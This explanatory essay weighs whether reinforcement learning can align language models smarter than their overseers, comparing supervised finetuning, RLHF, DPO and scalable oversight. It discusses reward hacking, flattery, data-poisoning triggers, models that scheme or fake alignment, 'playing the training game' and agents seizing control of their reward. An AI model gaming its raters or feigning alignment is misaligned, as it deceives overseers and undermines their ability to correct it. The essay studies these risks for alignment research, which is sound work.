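# Can reinforcement learning safely align language models that are smarter than their overseers?

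## How language models are trained, and where ratings come in

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how it behaves toward its users. Alignment is the part of this work that aims to make the model act as its developers and users intend, even when no one is monitoring it.

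Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the standard tools for alignment. The model produces answers, a person or a program rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Some researchers argue that nobody can do this safely once the model is smarter than its overseers, the people who judge its behaviour during training with whatever tools they have. These researchers think developers should instead train the model on examples of good behaviour. Others reply that overseers can make the ratings good enough, or that the danger would remain even if developers stopped using RL for alignment. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words for different training methods.

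### Learning from examples

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next at each position in a document. The training program then computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, which training lowers little by little through many small changes to the model's parameters.

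To see where this leads, write *p* for the distribution of the training text and *q* for the model's distribution. Cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy *H(p)* measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and changing the model does not affect it. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the loss is lowest when the model continues text in the same proportions as the training data does. The loss does not favour a true or decent continuation over a common one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers would want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

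Supervised finetuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss as pretraining, but on prompts paired with good responses, which developers collect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. The technical differences from pretraining are small. The loss usually counts only the tokens of the response, and the parameter updates are smaller. The developers of the open model OLMo 2, for example, set a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT.

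In both stages, the developer controls the result almost entirely through the choice of text. The model tends to copy any flaws in that text. But neither stage involves a score, so the model cannot learn to earn high scores that its outputs don't deserve.

### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning does not need an example of the right output. It needs a way of scoring outputs. The *policy* is the RL term for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. One prompt together with one complete answer usually counts as an episode, and a round of training goes as follows:

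1. The policy generates several answers to a prompt.
2. The rater, which may be a person, another model or a short program, gives each answer a score.
3. The training program subtracts the average score for that prompt from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The training program changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.
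5. The updated policy generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.425, so the update favours the 0.7 answer strongly and the 0.5 answer slightly, and it pushes the other two down. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the change to the parameters θ is proportional to

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)$$

where *A* is the advantage, π is the policy, and the gradient is the direction in which *y* becomes more probable. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) refine this update, mostly to keep it stable. Note that if we set *A* to 1 and take *y* from a dataset, we get the SFT update back. What RL adds is that the policy writes its own training text and that the rater decides how much each piece of it counts, including against.

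Developers seldom maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r(x,y)* is the score and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The first term rewards the policy for high-scoring answers. The second penalises it for drifting away from the reference model, with a weight β that the developer chooses. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the rater is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into giving the same few high-scoring answers to everything. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how much optimisation a training run has done, whatever the algorithm.

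The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much work β does:

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. A one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. So with β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model gives once in ten thousand tries would be given roughly 69 percent of the time if the rater scored it one point above all the rest. This is fine if the rater is right, but if the rater is wrong, a rare mistake has become the model's normal behaviour. The KL penalty is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

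### Where the ratings come from

The original method for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer themselves. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number in place of text, to predict these choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

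$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point difference in score means a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a three-point difference means a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. According to Lambert, the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and RL then used 31,000. During RL, the reward model scored new answers by extrapolating from the judgements it had been trained on, without a person reviewing each answer.

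Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI raters. A language model receives the prompt, the answers and instructions for judging them, and returns a verdict. People may contribute only a written rubric or a list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. AI judges can apparently be swayed by irrelevant features, since the judging prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the answers and the names of the assistants. Lambert reports that AI judges still tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests of rating accuracy.

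Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rates outputs with a program instead of a model of human preferences. The program runs unit tests on a piece of code, or compares a numerical answer with the known one, and returns pass or fail. This rating does not depend on what a reader finds convincing, but it can still be wrong, since code may pass the tests and fail on cases they leave out. RLVR is also limited to tasks whose results a program can check. In remarks that Simon Willison quoted in August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Much of what people mean by aligned behaviour is similarly hard to check.

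Most publicly used models are trained with several of these methods. Tülu 3, an open model with a fully published training recipe, was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR a far larger part of training for its reasoning model R1, running it on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving. It then used samples from the resulting model to build an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of RL that combined verifiable rewards with reward models. So a developer who wants to avoid RL for alignment may still use it to train the same parameters for mathematics and code.

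### Online and offline

Training is online when the rater scores episodes generated by the current policy, as it changes from step to step, and offline when the episodes come from a fixed collection that the policy being trained did not produce. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolate this difference by running the same loss function in both settings and changing only where the answers come from. In practice, training can also fall between the two.

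| Method | Source of the answers | Use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | None during training, though developers may filter the examples |
| DPO on fixed pairs | The reference model or another model, before training starts | Raises the better answer relative to the worse one |
| Rejection sampling | The model, once, before the finetuning | Keeps the best answers for SFT and drops the rest |
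| Iterated rejection sampling | The latest version of the model, afresh in each round | As above, round after round |
| Online DPO | The current policy, at every step | As in DPO, on fresh pairs |
| PPO, GRPO and similar | The current policy, at every step | Weights each answer by its advantage |

Rejection sampling, in the middle of the table, is simple enough to describe in full. The model writes a number of answers to each prompt, commonly ten to thirty or more. A reward model scores them. The developer keeps the top answer for each prompt, or else the top answers overall, and finetunes the model on these with the ordinary SFT loss. Someone who looks only at the finetuning step sees supervised learning. But the update is also the RL update with an advantage of 1 for the chosen answers and 0 for the others, and if the developer repeats the procedure in short rounds, generating new answers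 each time, it becomes hard to distinguish from online RL. (Best-of-N sampling uses the same generate-and-score step when a user asks a question, and does not change the model at all.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs a little algebra. They took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

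The term with *Z(x)* is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the term cancels. That leaves a loss that refers to the policy alone, where *y_w* is the answer people preferred and *y_l* the one they rejected:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

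The developer minimises this loss over a fixed set of pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. Online DPO uses the same loss, but during training the current policy generates each pair and a rater picks the better response.

Researchers disagree on whether DPO counts as RL. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", but they derive it from the RL objective and say that it optimises that objective implicitly. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "supervised learning-like", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also contrasts it with RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it in the chapter on RLHF. Tang and colleagues describe it both as the offline equivalent of policy-gradient RL and as a contrastive version of SFT. All of these descriptions are defensible, because DPO uses a supervised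 learning procedure to pursue an RL goal. The label matters when someone claims that finetuning can align a smarter model and RL cannot, since readers could take that as support for DPO or as a warning against it, depending on whether they class it as finetuning or offline RL. It is safer to consider how DPO works, which is by learning from a fixed dataset, as SFT does, while depending on somebody's judgement of which answer is better, as RL does.

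### Goodhart's law

Developers want honest and useful answers, and they use ratings, which record a rater's approval or a passed test, as a stand-in for those qualities. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people optimize hard for a stand-in. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

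Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus random error, so that picking the highest measurements also tends to pick large errors in the candidates' favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. They will be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. If goal and error vary equally and independently, candidates who are four points above average on the measure are, on average, only two points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. It is also fairly harmless, because the highest scorer is still the candidate expected to do best on the goal. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether such ordinary error belongs under Goodhart's law.

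In the extremal kind, optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge's readings may be a good guide to roof damage on ordinary days but too low in a hurricane, when the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. A reward model's scores may similarly become unreliable when RL produces answers quite unlike those in its training comparisons, and the KL penalty is there largely to prevent this. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to foresee than noise.

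Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise the marks in the register without improving what students have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. RL against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

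Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The stock example, which may be a legend, is the bounty that British officials in colonial India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the cobra population ended up larger than before. In RL the other agent would be the model. *Scaling Laws* says its experiments were unlikely to capture this effect, because its models were not capable enough for such strategies, and warns that its results might not extrapolate to models that are.

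With noise alone, more optimisation still brings some improvement. With the other three, the score can keep rising while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses. Researchers call training past that point over-optimisation. A related problem is reward hacking, where the model earns a high rating by exploiting a flaw in the rating instead of doing the task.

### What "smarter than its overseers" means

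In this dispute, a model counts as smarter than its overseers when they cannot reliably tell its good output from its bad output without help. Being better than them at a task is not enough, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. Many people who could not solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one, and a pocket calculator is easy to supervise even though it multiplies better than any overseer.

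This can hold in one domain and not in another, even for the same model and overseers. An overseer may see at once that an email is rude but have no idea whether fifty thousand lines of code contain a deliberate weakness. The word "unaided" also matters, since a proof checker or a second AI system may let people judge work that they could not judge alone. Such methods are called scalable oversight, and people disagree about how far they can extend human judgment.

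The effect of overseers' mistakes also depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent. If overseers pick the worse answer in, say, 30 percent of comparisons, regardless of its content, the errors average out, and a reward model with enough data will still rank the answers correctly. But if they consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model only learns that preference more precisely from more data, and RL makes confident wrong answers more common.

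## The case against aligning smarter models by reinforcement learning

Many people who work with RLHF expect it to fail at some point. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that RLHF relies on human supervision, and that humans won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better RLHF might solve from those it considers fundamental, such as people's inability to judge performance on difficult tasks well and models' ability to mislead them. Casper and colleagues still saw a place for RLHF as one safeguard among several.

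In *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that developers will have to stop using RL for alignment altogether. In the discussion below the post, he says that using RL to align a model smarter than us is "likely to be impossible to do safely/reliably", especially with online RL. He thinks developers should teach aligned behaviour by supervised training instead, preferably during pretraining.

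### The argument about raters

Dearnaley's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. RL sets a learner against a rater. Training pushes the learner toward whatever earns high ratings, and the rater has to make sure that only the desired behaviour earns them.
2. If a flaw in the ratings lets the learner score better than it deserves, and exploiting the flaw is no harder than behaving as desired, the learner will almost certainly exploit it.
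3. A rater without such flaws would have to be much smarter than the learner.
4. Nobody can build a rater much smarter than a frontier model, because the frontier model is already about the smartest system that anyone can build.
5. So RL is not a workable way to align frontier models as they approach and then exceed human ability.

RL can exploit a flaw in a reward model only if the policy sometimes writes answers that trigger it. If a reward model overrates any answer containing one particular string of sixty random words, the policy will practically never write that string, so RL has nothing to reinforce. Flattery is a more serious problem because models learn it from ordinary human text, it is easier than answering a hard question correctly, and it pushes the rater's mistakes in one direction. Dearnaley lists it among the reasons not to rely on human raters, along with their cost and the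 fact that a superintelligent model would be smarter than they are.

He classifies the problem as adversarial Goodhart, which may suggest a model that plans to deceive its rater. One commenter objected that a model in RL has no direct access to its reward and does not, by default, plan to get more of it, and that RL only reinforces good behaviour the model happened to produce. This describes the update fairly, but the argument doesn't need a scheming model, only a policy that sometimes produces overrated answers, because the update makes them more common whatever their cause. The objection does weaken the "almost certainly". A run of a million answers will contain about a hundred examples for RL to reinforce if the policy hits a flaw once in ten thousand tries, but probably none if it hits the flaw once in a billion.

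Dearnaley also worries that, even with a perfect rater, a model may earn high ratings throughout training because it has learned a goal that matches the rater's only in the situations it met there. For example, a model rewarded for honesty in settings where every lie is discovered may have learned to avoid getting caught. Inner alignment is researchers' name for the problem of giving a model the intended goal instead of a substitute like this.

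He considers this problem milder in supervised training, because the model is trained only to match text, so the main question is how much is lost in copying. But he concedes that a model could match all its training examples and still have a different goal, which would show only in new situations. Inner alignment is therefore a concern for both methods, and the case for preferring supervised training depends mostly on the argument about raters.

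### Why online RL ranks worst

Dearnaley ranks online RL as the most dangerous method, offline RL next and supervised training as the safest. The ranking depends on who decides which cases the rater has to judge accurately.

In online RL, changes in the policy also change what the rater has to judge. A rater that misjudges some kinds of answers can still be reliable on a fixed dataset that leaves them out, but not if the policy can learn to produce them. An online rater therefore has to be accurate on anything the policy might come to produce. Dearnaley adds that it has to work fast and without human help, since training would be too slow if a person had to think over every answer.

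In offline RL, the rater scores only a fixed collection of examples, so errors the rater would make on other examples don't affect training, and people can take their time over difficult cases. But training pushes the policy toward the highest scores, and the highest-scoring behaviour it can find may lie outside the collection. When people use the model, it may then act in ways that no rater assessed. For this reason, Dearnaley regards offline RL as dangerously prone to Goodhart's law, although less so than online RL.

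Supervised training does not teach a model to maximize a score. If the training data is 99 percent good and 1 percent bad, Dearnaley expects a sufficiently capable model to behave well about 99 percent of the time, because it learns to reproduce the proportions in its data. The bad 1 percent remains, but the training does not push the model toward it.

The exact solution of the RL objective in the previous section shows how large the contrast can be. If a reference model gives bad answers 1 percent of the time and the rater mistakenly scores them one point above good ones, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives bad answers 99.6 percent of the time. If the rater correctly scores them one point below good ones, their share falls to about one in two million. Supervised training limits the harm from a bad rater, but it also gives up most of the benefit of a good one.

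### When 99 percent good data gives 99 percent good behaviour

The 99 percent figure is a theoretical expectation for a model that fits its data perfectly and receives prompts like those in the data. Dearnaley mentions both conditions and lists several things that can distort the fit, such as the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent.

The figure is also an average. A language model learns what to write in each context, so if the data is 99 percent good overall but consistently bad on one subject, the model will learn to be consistently bad on that subject. An attacker can exploit this by planting a few documents in which bad behaviour follows a rare phrase. The phrase may then trigger the behaviour far more often than the planted documents' share of the data would suggest. When a commenter raised data poisoning, Dearnaley replied that he had not known attackers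 could exploit the gap between the training data and the model's output, but found it plausible.

Situations that the training data doesn't cover at all are harder still. A commenter on Dearnaley's *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* (2026) gave an example. Developers will never train a model on a convincing argument against their own alignment method, because if they had one they would choose another method. The data therefore does nothing to determine how a superintelligent model would respond to such an argument. Dearnaley accepts that no machine learning method fully solves the problem of new situations. But he argues that RL routinely moves a model away from its data, whereas a model from supervised training leaves its data only when a prompt leads it to. He also expects more capable models to handle new situations better, and developers to retrain them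 as society changes.

Even where the figure holds, 99 percent may not be good enough. An agent that takes a hundred actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being bad, has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding a bad one. In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Dearnaley proposes having several models check one another. He calculates that a majority vote among three models, each 99 percent reliable, would be right about 99.97 percent of the time. As he points out, this requires their failures to be independent. Models that learn from the same data will tend to go wrong on the same inputs, and if they always fail together, three models are no safer than one.

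Dearnaley offers another reason for optimism in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). People commonly run language models with a setting that discards the least likely few percent of possible next tokens, which is why models trained on a web full of typing errors hardly ever misspell a word. The same setting would prevent rare bad behaviour if that behaviour had to begin with one very unlikely token. But Dearnaley notes that a model could also reach bad behaviour through a series of choices that are each only somewhat unlikely.

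### The labelling recipe

Under his 2025 post, Dearnaley asks what RL could achieve that supervised training on labelled examples could not. He then gives a recipe for replacing any RL scheme:

1. Take the rater from the RL scheme and turn it into a classifier with two verdicts, good enough and not good enough.
2. Collect a large set of episodes that match the behaviour the finished model should show, and run the classifier over them.
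3. Pretrain the model on the labelled episodes with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. When using the model, ask for text that carries the "good" label.

Researchers call this conditional training. The bad episodes stay in the data so that the model learns to tell bad behaviour from good. The two-way verdict is meant to limit the effect of Goodhart's law. Training a model toward the highest score favours the answers that the rater overestimates most. With a pass mark, an answer that the rater greatly overestimates counts no more than one that barely passes, so training doesn't push the model to produce it more often than it appears in the labelled data.

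Dearnaley describes the method as "basically equivalent to offline RL plus a satisficing approach to the rating", where satisficing means accepting anything above a threshold, though how close the equivalence is depends on the mathematics of thresholds. Elsewhere in the discussion he makes a much stronger claim, that the output would be functionally equivalent to that of the RL-trained model, whatever RL scheme the developer started from. That can be true only if the labelled episodes already contain whatever RL would have discovered. Dearnaley acknowledges this, saying that if he is right, RL could be indispensable only where developers have no other way to produce some of the data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is exactly the case for inventive work, such as a business plan that nobody has thought of before.

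The 2024 post describes what the recipe might look like at full scale. Its title refers to Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that simple methods that use a lot of data and computation tend to beat intricate ones. Dearnaley starts with the simplest version he can think of, training a model only on text in which every character cares above all about the well-being of humanity. He rejects this because the model would not understand the real, fairly selfish people it was supposed to help.

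He therefore proposes synthetic training data with two kinds of text. One shows human behaviour as it is, including deceit and crime. The other shows AIs that always act for the good of humanity, with markers around everything they say, do or think. When someone uses the finished model, the software starts each answer inside the AI markers and ends it if the model starts to write outside them. The model could predict what a starving man with a knife will say to a wealthy stranger in a dark park, but it would never answer from that man's point of view. It could still quote people inside a second pair of markers, and the training examples would show AIs breaking off such quotations before they revealed anything dangerous.

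Dearnaley guessed in 2024 that a human-level system would need around a quadrillion tokens of this data, roughly ten billion books. Hiring people to write it would cost about $100 trillion. Having AI models write and check it would cost about $40 billion at 2024 prices, compared with perhaps $100 billion for the training run. The 2025 post suggests saving money by testing changes to the data through finetuning, and repeating the pretraining only after those changes work.

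His reasons have also shifted somewhat. In 2024 he was at least as concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. He argued that no later training can fully remove behaviour a model learned in pretraining, because a suitable prompt can always bring it back. This argument supports changing the pretraining data, and it counts against finetuning and DPO as well as RL.

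### A different reason to avoid reward

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants to avoid maximising reward, but he doesn't trust imitation either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a capable agent that maximises reward has a reason to seize control of the reward, and that an agent that learns by imitating people may pick up their deceitfulness and their drive to survive. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Developers could also use a Scientist AI to guard an agent, blocking any action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm.

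Dearnaley's recipe would not remove this concern, since it produces an agent that imitates well-behaved AI characters. Bengio's plan has a different gap. Many developers want systems that act, and a guard only limits what another system does, so someone still has to train the agent being guarded.

### How far the argument reaches

The premises about raters also apply to RL used to build capability. When Byrnes asked about that use, Dearnaley answered that RL on a system at or above human level would exploit flaws in the ratings whatever its purpose. He allowed that a program that checks mathematical proofs might have no flaws to exploit, but he could not see how to build anything comparable for alignment.

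This exception weakens the argument. A proof checker is a simple program, far less intelligent than the mathematicians whose proofs it checks, so an unexploitable rater does not always have to be smarter than the learner. The claim that it must be is much more plausible for human values, where no fixed procedure can settle whether an answer is good. Many tasks fall in between, such as writing code that is graded by unit tests, and researchers have to measure how badly RL exploits the gaps in those tests.

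The premise needs evidence for human values too. Unaided human raters will fail if the model is smarter than they are in the sense defined earlier, but developers can give them more time, AI assistants and access to the model's internal workings. The argument does not show that all such help must be inadequate. Dearnaley says he is not an expert on RL and relies on papers by people who are. Casper and colleagues, whom he cites, give good reasons to think that rating is difficult, but they do not prove it impossible.

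The recipe also needs its own rater to label the episodes. Dearnaley argues that this job is easier, since the labels only have to be right on a fixed collection and people can help with them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* adds that the collection comes from people and earlier models, so the labeller never has to outwit the model being trained. This is an advantage, but it also means that the collection contains no examples of a system smarter than those people and models behaving well. If the labellers share a blind spot, such as a tendency to believe confident falsehoods, they will label those falsehoods as good and the model will reproduce them on request.

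Dearnaley expects to align a superintelligent model in stages. He assumes that developers would first use his alternative to RL on research assistants of roughly human ability, which would then help prepare the data for smarter successors. His case against RL, however, is about models that are already smarter than their overseers. Overseers can still judge much of what a human-level model does, so RL is less dangerous at that stage too. A fair comparison would have to examine how well each method works as models become smarter than their overseers, with the same AI assistance available to both.

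Dearnaley counts DPO as finetuning, which his conclusion treats as safe. But DPO can also move the policy away from the answers in its fixed pairs, which is what he objects to in offline RL, so anyone who accepts his reasoning should be just as wary of DPO.

By 2026 he no longer ruled out RL, but in *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* he said that supervised alignment had to come first. He feared that a model might settle early on into the role of a schemer that only pretends to be aligned. RL gives feedback that is sparser and easier to fake than that of next-token training, so it could strengthen this role and make it very hard to remove. Two months later, in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, he wrote that "Minimizing or if possible eliminating our use of RL seems advisable".

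Developers who have adopted the supervised part of his proposal have also kept RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a complement to post-training. In *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* (2026), Dearnaley welcomed Anthropic's adoption of the approach for its Claude models. But according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company combines documents about aligned behaviour with supervised examples and varied RL environments, and all three reduce misbehaviour in test scenarios that were not part of training.

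In the same research, Anthropic's researchers say they now believe that most of Claude's harmful conduct in tests where it acted as an agent came from the pretrained model, and that the RLHF of the time, which was mostly ordinary chat, did too little to discourage it. They had previously suspected that faulty rewards in post-training were encouraging this conduct. The finding supports Dearnaley's emphasis on pretraining data, but RL failed here because it covered too few situations, not because the model outwitted its raters.

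## The case that reinforcement learning can be supervised well enough

Few supporters of RL defend having people rate a model's outputs without help. Jan Leike worked on RLHF at DeepMind and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out to align systems much smarter than people. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that the kind of RLHF behind ChatGPT would not scale, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the model is doing. He wanted to give the raters better help through scalable oversight, which he called a natural continuation of RLHF.

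### Judging is easier than doing

Dearnaley's argument requires a rater much smarter than the learner. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind made nearly the opposite assumption, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike pointed out that people can compare smartphones they could never build. Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. For problems in the class called NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a quick way to find solutions to the hardest of them.

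If most of what an AI system does is like this, a rater can be weaker than the policy and still rate its outputs correctly. Researchers hope to extend this advantage by having AI systems help with the judging, and have proposed several ways to do so.

Recursive reward modelling splits the work of judging into easier tasks and trains an AI helper for each. Leike and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that designs computer chips. Few people could rate a finished design, but helpers could simulate its speed, calculate how much heat it gives off and look for security holes, and a person could use their reports to rate it. Developers train the helpers by RL too, on tasks that people can already judge. The chip designer can later become a helper in judging something larger. Errors can build up, since a helper that overlooks one kind of fault will let it into every system it helps to train.

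In critique, a model reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). An overseer who would never find a deliberate weakness in fifty thousand lines of code may still confirm it once a model points to the line. The critic needs its own reward, such as one for each flaw a person confirms, because a model rewarded only for highly rated answers gains nothing by exposing their flaws.

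In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method in which two models defend different answers in front of a judge, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. A long argument for a false answer must contain a mistake at some step, and the opponent can challenge that step until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check.

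They also proved a result for an idealised version of debate. A judge limited to quick computations can check solutions to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge never gets the final point wrong. Human judges make mistakes, and some questions, such as whether a policy is fair, may not depend on a single point that a judge can check.

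The main weakness of the argument that judging is easier than producing is that judges can only apply criteria they know about. The engineers who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge accounted for steady wind pressure, but not for the wind-induced twisting that destroyed it in 1940. Checking the design against the accepted criteria was easier than producing it, but noticing the missing criterion would have taken more understanding than either. An overseer rating a smarter model's plan may be in the same position. AI helpers solve this only if one of them knows what the overseer has missed and reports it. Helpers built from the same pretrained model as the policy may well miss whatever the policy misses.

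Leike did not claim that these methods would be enough for a system vastly smarter than people. He expected the eventual solution to look quite different, perhaps with some formal verification, and said nobody yet knew what it would be. His plan was to use scalable oversight to align an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which would then work out how to align its successor. Dearnaley also wants to start with research assistants of roughly human ability, so their disagreement is about how to train the first trustworthy one.

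### Does a model trained on reward want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed the idea that a model trained on reward will come to want reward. Some fears about RL rest on this idea, because a model that wanted reward would look for ways to get it without doing the task. In the algorithms Turner was discussing, such as PPO, the training program uses reward after the model has acted, to decide how strongly to reinforce what it did. The model does not need to know about the reward. Turner compared reward to a chisel, which shapes the model's thinking without becoming what the model thinks about.

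He concluded that a model's goals depend on which computations led to the rewarded actions. If a cleaning robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it do that, which might be something like a drive to tidy up. If the robot could also get reward by pressing a button but never presses it during training, training doesn't strengthen a tendency to press it. Similarly, people may know that a drug would strongly stimulate the brain's reward system and still not want to try it.

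The update rule supports him on this. In the simplest possible policy, which stores one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, the average update to an answer's number is

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y\,|\,x)\,A(x,y)$$

Training barely reinforces an answer that the policy almost never gives, however large the answer's advantage. An exploit that the policy writes once in a billion tries will probably never appear in a run of a million answers. Yet if the rater scores that exploit three points above everything else, the policy that exactly maximizes the RL objective with β = 0.1 would write it 99.99 percent of the time. The theoretical optimum can therefore be a very poor guide to what a training run will produce.

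However, an exploit can become more likely during training. A model that earns slightly higher ratings for mild flattery learns to flatter more often, which makes it more likely to produce stronger flattery that it would hardly ever have written before. Training can reach an exploit that was initially very unlikely this way if each step toward it earns a higher reward.

A capable model might also find the exploit by reasoning, as Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A model that understands how developers train it could work out what its raters will approve of, including what they will approve of by mistake, and do that. Cotra called this "playing the training game". It earns high ratings on many different tasks, so RL would reinforce it on all of them. Turner's own account of reinforcement predicts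 this result once such reasoning appears, because the computation that leads to the reward is then reasoning about the rater.

Turner argued that RL doesn't automatically make a model value reward, not that a model could never come to value it. His argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a model's goal directly from its reward function. It does not address exploits that the model does sample, whatever its goals are, or systems that search through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward. Cotra's reply depends on whether models in training actually reason about their raters, which developers can try to measure. OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with set thresholds for blocking a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

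### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Developers can also change which exploits RL is able to find. In tasks with several steps, ordinary RL credits early steps with later rewards, so a model can learn to prepare an exploit in one step and get rewarded for it in a later one, even if the first step looks harmless.

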